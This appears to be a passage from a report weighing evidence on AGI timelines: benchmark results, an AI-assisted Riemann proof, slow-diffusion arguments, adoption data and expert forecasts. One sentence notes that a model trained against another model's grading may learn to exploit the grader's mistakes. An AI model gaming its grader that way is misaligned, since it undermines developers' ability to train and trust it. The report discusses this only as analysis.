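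He also criticised reinforcement learning, which typically rewards a whole attempt according to its final answer. So a model that makes mistakes before reaching the right answer learns to repeat those mistakes too.

Karpathy's ten-year estimate is an experienced engineer's judgement rather than a calculation, and one of the gaps he identified began to close almost immediately. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically have worked since.

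### Tests that are hard to memorise

Sceptics' arguments are easier to assess when someone turns them into a test. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published one such test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. He argued that a test of intelligence should measure how well a system learns something new, because a system can acquire almost any skill with enough practice.

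Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. The test tasks are secret, so memorised answers shouldn't help.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses rules that interact or depend on context. ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, replaces the grids with small games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and is scored partly on how many moves it needs compared with people. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the mathematics test already described, has research-level problems.

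| Test | Best AI score at launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Low single digits, March 2025 | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 30.2%, Claude Opus 5, July 2026; 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra also has a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, from the same day as its 62.7%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and manages its record of the game so far. The ARC Prize Foundation got 62.7% with its standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and uses that score for comparisons. It got 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the context window. Much of the model's difficulty therefore seems to have been keeping track of a long game,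 which better record-keeping fixed. This is evidence against the strongest claims about continual learning, though a game is much shorter than a year in a job.

High scores don't prove that models now reason about new problems as people do. In December 2025 the foundation reported that Gemini 3 had used ARC's colour code in its reasoning although it wasn't in the prompt, which suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training. Practice on similar puzzles may explain some of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores. It is a weaker explanation for ARC-AGI-3, where each game has its own rules, but developers have had months to build practice games. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

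Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, found errors in 42% of the test's problems across all tiers and issued a corrected set in June 2026, so the first and last scores in the table come from slightly different tests. OpenAI also funded the test and has access to many of the problems. But in 2026 AI systems began to answer questions that nobody had answered before, and prior access can't explain that success.

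### The Riemann hypothesis

The run of results began in May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the fairly well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September the company announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts this history up to 20 November, when Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

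The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. It implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says a series of linked transformations can replace that technique, and he credits Claude with calculating how many the proof needed. He admitted that his account of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

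Lean can confirm that an argument proves the theorem stated in the file, but not that this theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, describes how the volunteers who maintain Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, checked both. Alpöge proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal version, so it is unlikely that someone wrote an easier one to fit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checking programs accepted it, including two that come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument.

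According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland went further in separate checks and found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems include a generalised hypothesis for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broadest versions mathematicians have conjectured.

The logic is therefore about as secure as machine checking can make it, but human understanding is well behind. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that no mathematician had read the 76,000-line version through when it came out. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has checked that version by machine and is writing an explanation with AI help. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes his 265-page draft as incomplete, with several intermediate results still lacking a proof that people can readily follow.

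The company Axiom Math has announced an extension to further functions, but Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that the extension assumes three outside results, which someone still has to check against the published theorems. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president said in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

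### What the sceptics reply

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it brings AGI much closer. He argued that Claude needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it, that the proof had so far yielded no new concepts, and that it depended on Lean and Mathlib, which have no counterpart in fields like medicine. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't generalise.

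He is right about the guidance. Alpöge chose the approach, and nobody has shown that Claude would have found it alone. But the work took about six weeks, going by the dates in Alpöge's statement, as summarised in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Claude also wrote all the code for the shortened proof, while Anthropic's researchers mainly gave direction and suggestions.

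Marcus's point about new concepts already looks weaker. He wrote two days after the announcement and cited a length of 250,000 pages, which Alpöge later admitted was a joke. Root.cz reports that Rubinstein's draft has since set out the central argument in 15 steps, with a surprising link between prime numbers and elliptic curves. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, and this link is such a connection if Rubinstein's account holds up.

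The original proof is about seven times the size of Mathlib, and much of it builds theory that Mathlib lacked, so the existing library contributed less than Marcus suggests. But Lean's checking was indispensable, and Marcus can fairly say that a neural network paired with a rule-following checker is the kind of hybrid he has long recommended.

When Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was here, LeCun answered that it was a strange kind that still couldn't manage level-5 driving, meaning driving anywhere a person could. Most teenagers, he wrote, learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes objections that driverless cars already carry passengers and that the teenager had 17 years of training first. Driverless taxis do weaken his example, although they work only in chosen areas. The 17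 years support his argument, which is that 20 hours is enough because teenagers have already spent years watching the world.

### Failed predictions and surviving ones

Some sceptical predictions have clearly failed. In a 2022 interview LeCun said that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. His formula for accumulating errors has also predicted poorly, since a 17-million-line proof would be impossible if models couldn't find and repair their mistakes.

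People who weren't critics of language models also underestimated them. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in about 2035, and superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

Marcus has a more mixed record. In 2022 he offered Musk a bet on five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029. One was to convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. He is close to being wrong about that, although nobody has tested whether AI can do it for every proof. Another was to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Claude's C compiler is much longer than that, but few human programmers meet the "bug-free" standard. A third was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen,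 and no robot is close to doing so. His forecast that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields has been right so far.

The claim about continual learning also holds in a narrower form. Models still don't retain new skills from their work, but they can do far more without that ability than once seemed possible.

### Work that no computer can check

A perfect checker changes what an unreliable model can do. Suppose a model solves a problem on only 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

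1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ

which for 500 attempts is 99.3%. With Lean, the model can discard the failures and keep the success. Without a checker, someone has 500 answers, most of them wrong, and no cheap way to find the right one. The same applies in training, where a checker can reward millions of correct answers without a person reading any of them.

This is why a Riemann proof is weak evidence that AI can negotiate a contract or, in Understanding AI's example, plan a wedding. It may be stronger evidence that AI can do AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that "you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. If he is right, automated researchers might develop the missing abilities, and general intelligence could arrive sooner than the sceptics expect even if they are right about today's models.

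Developers are also trying to make more work checkable, for instance by having one model grade another's answers against written criteria. But the model being trained may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, thinks the remaining obstacle is smaller. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* reports his view that models are already intelligent enough to far surpass people in every field but lack knowledge of particular fields and their working methods. Companies could supply that knowledge one field at a time. Wang has an obvious interest in this being true. But if he is right, performance in law or medicine should, contrary to Marcus's prediction, rise quickly once developers train for it, even without anything like Lean.

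Writing is an early test, but the results are hard to interpret because no program can settle disagreements about quality. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asked them to predict what came next. She found that they wrote better this way than when simply asked to write, but that good prose was still very hard to get. Mowshowitz, who reports her experiment, calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. Dan Hendrycks, the ten-ability test's lead author, says that Google's latest model, Gemini Neon, is great at it.

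## The case that society will change slowly whatever the models can do

Marcus and LeCun doubt that today's methods will produce general intelligence. Other sceptics accept that AI may keep improving quickly but expect its effects on society to take decades. The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan. It compares AI to electricity, which changed almost everything, but only as fast as people could rebuild things around it.

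Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warns readers not to assume that a disappointing model supports this view or that a breakthrough refutes it, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count against their view. They also cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but those about its social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

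### Four steps, each with its own pace

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from laboratory to society into four steps:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies build products on it, such as a code editor that writes and tests programs.
3. People and firms start using the products and learn what they are good for.
4. Organisations, professions and laws change to fit.

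Most AGI forecasts concern how capable models will become. Turning those models into products is slower where mistakes have serious consequences, because being usually right isn't enough for a medical device, for example, and regulators want evidence from trials. Much of what skilled workers know has also never been written down, so developers discover what a product lacks only by trying it in real workplaces.

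The third step depends on how fast people change their habits, and on who pays when something goes wrong. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but this included software that transcribes their notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Doctors remain liable for malpractice whatever a chatbot advises.

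The fourth step can take the longest because many parties have to agree. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems this causes are obvious.

Speeding up one step does little to speed up the others. Suppose the four steps take 2, 3, 5 and 20 years. If AI cut the first two to nothing, the total would fall only from 30 years to 25. This is why Kapoor and Narayanan don't think self-improving AI would speed up social change much. They think the main limits lie outside the technology, so a better design can't remove them.

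Some gains also cancel out. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, the lawyers have become more productive, but the court is no closer to a verdict.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but American factories saw little benefit until the 1920s. In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that drove every machine through belts. Early adopters replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required new factories, new managers and retrained workers, and few owners would tear down a working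 factory for those gains.

Economists have found the same delay with computers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs, like the letter J. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and it assigns ten of them to redesign how everyone works. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The redesign is valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count it as output. If the redesign later makes all 100 workers 20% more productive, output rises to 120 units.

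The J-curve can be used to excuse almost any slow results, because a technology that will never bring gains can look the same in its early years as one that eventually will. Electrification is also only one precedent. The economist Paul Krugman thinks it is a good choice but gives equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which no radical new technology drove, and the boom from information technology, which ended disappointingly early. The economist Diane Coyle writes in Project Syndicate's *Will the AI Revolution Lead to Greater Prosperity?* (2024) that new technologies rarely raise living standards at once and often cause profound disruption.

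### Many users, few results

In November 2025 American firms appeared to be using AI less. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI to produce goods and services in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from the answers that the employment-weighted share of firms using AI had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall at the largest firms. Another tracker found that 12.6% of working-age adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2025, barely more than the 12.1% of a year earlier.

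Adoption has since picked up again. In response to a broader Census question about AI use in any business function, about 18% of firms reported using it in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Growth has been steady, but nearly four in five firms still reported no use.

Surveys of managers find much wider use, partly because the questions and the firms differ. The largest covered executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports the results, from a working paper by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The consultancy McKinsey published a survey in August 2026. That month, Goldman Sachs, a bank, surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small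 businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers the results, which came out in October.

| Survey | Use of AI | Effects so far |
|---|---|---|
| NBER | 69% of firms | 89% report no effect on productivity over three years, and more than 90% none on jobs |
| McKinsey | 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up agents, from 27% a year earlier | 37% of firms report any effect on operating profit, no more than a year earlier |
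| Goldman Sachs | 86% of owners, from 56% in 2024 | 15% have fully integrated AI into their core operations |

None of these surveys measures productivity directly, and Goldman Sachs's respondents are probably more ambitious than most small-business owners. But all three found that AI use had spread much further than results. One reason is that much of the use is light. The executives in the NBER survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that only 18% of the small-business owners who used AI used agents.

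On average, the NBER's executives thought AI had raised productivity by about 0.3% over three years. *High hopes*, a post on an investment blog, notes that this matches the low forecast of Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the American economy, that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of that within ten years, and that doing so would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%:

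0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7% over ten years

The 20% reflects what models could do at the time. AGI would by definition be able to do far more, so we can't learn much from that estimate about an economy with AGI. The 23% is more relevant to the slow view because it concerns what firms find worth doing rather than what AI can do.

Software should be where AI pays off first. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. Slow steps elsewhere in the process could explain this. Suppose coding is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, which is what a 180% increase means. The time per release falls to

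0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, and a team can make 1 / 0.77 ≈ 1.3 times as many releases. The 36% is chosen to fit, and more coding activity may not mean faster progress. But on these assumptions even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, unless AI also sped up the design, testing and approval that make up the rest.

### Young workers and skipped hires

The best evidence that AI is already changing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford University. They used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare people of the same age in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Employment had fallen among the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, but had largely remained stable among older workers in the same jobs. In their August 2026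 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, by contrast, found no significant effect on pay or hours when they linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. They could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. However, their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before coding agents worked well. Critics of the Stanford study also note that American technology firms cut hiring in 2022 as interest rates rose, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed in 2026 that unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

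Employers may be cutting back more by skipping hires than by laying people off, which would reconcile some of these findings. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that 26% of small businesses using AI had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off because of it. They were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off. An owner who skips a hire can truthfully report an unchanged workforce, and the person not hired is often young. So AI may well be making it harder to start a career in some occupations, though how much of the 19% gap it explains is unsettled.

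### Revenue that doesn't look slow

People who expect faster change point to what customers pay. In late 2025 the AI industry earned about $50 billion a year, according to Mint, and JPMorgan Chase estimated that it would need about $650 billion a year to justify the investment planned to 2030. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which multiplies a recent month's sales by twelve, was about $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's figure was near $70 billion. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies together were earning well over twice as much as the whole industry had less than a year earlier.

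Such fast growth in spending on AI is good evidence that some customers find it valuable, since they rarely increase their spending that quickly on something they don't use. But it doesn't show that organisations have changed how they work. A firm can triple its spending on AI while its programmers still wait for the same approvals as before.

User numbers can also overstate how much people use AI. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this shows how fast people try a free product, and that the next 100 million took about a year. In a talk to the World Bank, Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that long after ChatGPT's reasoning models were released, fewer than 1% of its free users and 7% of its paying users chose them on a given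 day.

That last example also counts against his argument. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically without users changing their habits.

### An AI that joins like a new employee

A general system might remove much larger obstacles in the same way. Owners had to rebuild factories for electric motors because a motor can't work out where it is needed. Firms already have job descriptions, managers and trial periods for taking on people. An AI that could read the files, ask questions and learn on the job might take over a role without anyone redesigning the firm. Today's models can't do this reliably, so the speed of adoption depends heavily on continual learning. Even an ideal AI employee would need someone to accept liability for its mistakes, and in medicine or law it would need permission to practise. But office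 work without such restrictions could change much faster than factories did. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, also argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI will continue to behave like past technologies.

AI companies are the clearest exception to slow diffusion. They build the model, use it themselves and can reorganise their own teams, often without waiting for a customer or a regulator. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic comes from this kind of use. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. That part of their argument looks less secure now. They acknowledge that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI starts to improve itself.

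*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, examines their answer by asking whether anyone can develop AGI in isolation from the real world. If an AI has to learn medicine or management by practising them, progress inside AI companies will eventually have to wait for access to hospitals and offices, but it won't have to wait if simulations and written records are enough.

Slow diffusion offers even less protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need the hospital to change how it works. They also think freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. They are less worried about such attacks for reasons separate from diffusion. They expect defenders to benefit from AI as well, and they want governments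 to help defenders prepare. They point out that a reader can accept their account of the economy and reject their account of safety.

### What it would mean in 2028

Kapoor and Narayanan told the *AI 2027* team that the world in 2027 would look much like 2025. Present trends suggest similarly little change by 2028. If the Census figure for AI use keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, about 36% of American firms will be using AI at the end of that year. The executives in the NBER survey expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% between 2026 and 2028, though 60% of them expect no effect on productivity. They also expect AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the same period, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. Few of them were probably imagining AGI when they answered.

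None of this makes AGI by 2028 less likely. Negele and colleagues warn against inferring what AI can do from how widely people use it, and a company could have a system that meets Legg's definition of minimal AGI while most offices still use chatbots to edit emails. Employment and living standards could then change slowly for years after AGI arrived, as the slow view predicts. Governments that relied on productivity or unemployment figures to detect AGI would learn of it late. By then, the attackers and AI companies that can use it without waiting for anyone else would have had years to do so.

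## What surveys, panels and forecasting platforms say

Governments can ask people what they expect instead of waiting for economic statistics. Thousands of researchers, forecasters and members of the public have estimated when AI will reach general intelligence, with median dates ranging from 2028 to 2050. Almost all of them answered before the autumn of 2026, when AI produced its most important results in mathematics and METR estimated how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Publication dates can make the answers look more recent than they are, since one large survey of AI researchers appeared 21 months after they answered.

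### Two surveys of AI researchers

That survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues was the third round. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth, which ran in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

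Respondents estimated the year by which there is a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that outperforms people at every task, will exist. Their combined estimate was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 round and 2047 in the 2023 round. When asked about automating every occupation, they estimated 2098.

The published summary of the 2024 round does not include a figure for 2028. In the 2023 round, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Linear interpolation between those points gives 12% by 2028. The median date in the 2024 round is five years earlier, so that round's figure for 2028 is probably a little higher.

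The most recent survey is much smaller. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI research papers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

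Of the 103 respondents, 46.6% expected AGI by October 2028. This is a share of respondents, not a probability, because someone who chose "three to five years" might still think 2028 quite possible. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten points, and people who agree to an online survey aren't a random sample. No later survey of AGI dates appears to have been published yet, so the newest answers came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

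### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. Of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with a strong measured record on short-term forecasting questions.

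The panel answered the AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

The institute gives no figure for 2028 either, but experts' conditional 25% by 2039 allows a rough estimate. Spread evenly over the 13.6 years from the survey to the end of 2039, that 25% would give the 2.6 years to the end of 2028

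0.80 × 0.25 × 2.6 / 13.6 ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. The true figure is probably nearer 1% or 2%, since the panel's dates imply that the yearly chance starts low and rises. Some members surely think 2028 much likelier than that, but a median hides them.

Questions that ask forecasters to predict their panel's answers are easy to misread, and the institute once misread one itself. *Introducing LEAP* presented 23% as the experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that description. A forecaster can expect 23% of colleagues to choose it while personally thinking rapid progress has almost no chance of happening. The institute has since corrected the report. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says the institute's blog summary of another wave left out nuance from the full report. Good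 Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how people describe them, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

### Metaculus, Samotsvety and FutureSearch

Each of Metaculus's two AGI questions requires a single system to pass four tests.

| Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test (seem human to a judge) in text | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges who try to expose it |
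| Score at least 90% on sentences where common sense settles what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
| Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car with robotic hands |

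Metaculus's question list for 26 July 2026 showed a median of 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. The 2028 median implies slightly more than a 50% chance of weakly general AI by the end of that year. For the first general AI system, TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reported that the forecast in early 2026 was a 25% chance by 2029, with a median of 2033. That suggests a 20% to 25% chance by the end of 2028. TechBullion misdates the median in Grace's 2023 survey by seven years, so its other figures need some caution.

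The easier question limits how many SAT exams a system can have seen in training. Today's models are far better at mathematics than the SAT requires, but a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than the ten exams at which the limit is set. Some of the forecast wait until 2028 may therefore be for a system that meets the question's terms, rather than for a more capable one.

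Samotsvety is a small forecasting team with an excellent competitive record. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) reports a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast of a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and 50% by 2041, and TechBullion also describes a January 2026 update by eight forecasters. Both articles almost certainly have the year wrong, because Samotsvety published those two figures, from eight forecasters, in January 2023. The figures would also be very odd as a new forecast, because they would make AGI about as likely in the remaining months of 2026 as in the following four years combined.

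A straight line between Samotsvety's two points gives about 15% by 2028. But 10 of those 15 points were for the years to 2026, which are almost over. Without them, the chance for the next two years is

(15 − 10) / (100 − 10) ≈ 6%

The forecasting company FutureSearch tracks individuals' forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that a group's forecast can change just because different people are answering, whereas a change in one person's forecast is a real change of mind. Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures Project, for example, moved to later dates during 2025, as did Kokotajlo and Lifland before moving to earlier ones in 2026. The chart's author rounded all forecasts to one of four dates, the last of them April 2026, and had to guess many of the ranges, so the chart is more useful for seeing the direction of change than for estimating the chance of AGI by 2028.

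### The answers side by side

| Source | When people answered | Who | What they forecast | Median | Chance by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | January 2023, almost certainly | 8 forecasters | AGI | 2041 | 15% when made, about 6% now |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | HLMI | 2042 | Roughly 10–15% |
| FutureSearch | 2023 to April 2026 | Individuals with several forecasts | AGI, variously defined | None | None |
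| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Experts | AGI, as judged by the panel | 2050, if before 2100 | 4% at most |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Probably similar |
| Metaculus | To July 2026 | About 1,800 users | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | Just over 50% |
| Metaculus | To July 2026 | About 1,900 users | First general AI system | October 2032 | 20–25% |
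| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AGI | Three to five years away | 47% of respondents expect it by October 2028 |

Most figures in the last column are rough calculations from two points on a curve, and averaging the column would be a mistake. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range instead of a median. Its example, which pools earlier answers about tasks and occupations, puts the probability of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, a 55-year range that a median alone would not show.

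### How earlier forecasts turned out

For a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. Over a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like predictions that had already failed.

Several of the medians above fit the same pattern. The year 2042 was 18 years away when AI Impacts' respondents named it, and the panel's 2047 and 2050 were 21 and 24 years away. That distance suits a forecaster because it is near enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to check soon. This is a reason to suspect the dates, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Not every survey fits the pattern, since AI Impacts' respondents in 2016 named a year 45 years away.

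Short-term forecasts are easier to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 experts and superforecasters. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both forecast AI progress in mathematics poorly. AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Participants had deliberated in four stages over four months, according to Hadshar (2023) in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

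The present panel has a similar problem. The institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert in its survey on AI research and development, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, was substantially underestimating progress. In the April–May survey, members forecast the longest software task that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so more than four-fifths of the growth the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened.

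Members have also been slow to change their minds. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 of them rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Someone who expects society to change slowly could defend such small movements, because better benchmark scores needn't mean a bigger impact by 2040, but the panel's repeated underestimates of benchmark scores are harder to defend.

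People who expect fast progress have made the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known public predictions by September 2026 and judged four wrong, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one it judged right was that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, the same event to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. These five predictions were chosen because they attracted attention, so they aren't a fair sample of anyone's record.

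*AI 2027* offers a better test of a fast forecast, because its authors wrote down many dated predictions and later graded them. In February 2026 they judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace in their scenario, as Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the figure at roughly 65% and worked out what it implied. The scenario has AI taking over coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that takes

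23 / 0.65 ≈ 35 months

which moves the date to about March 2028.

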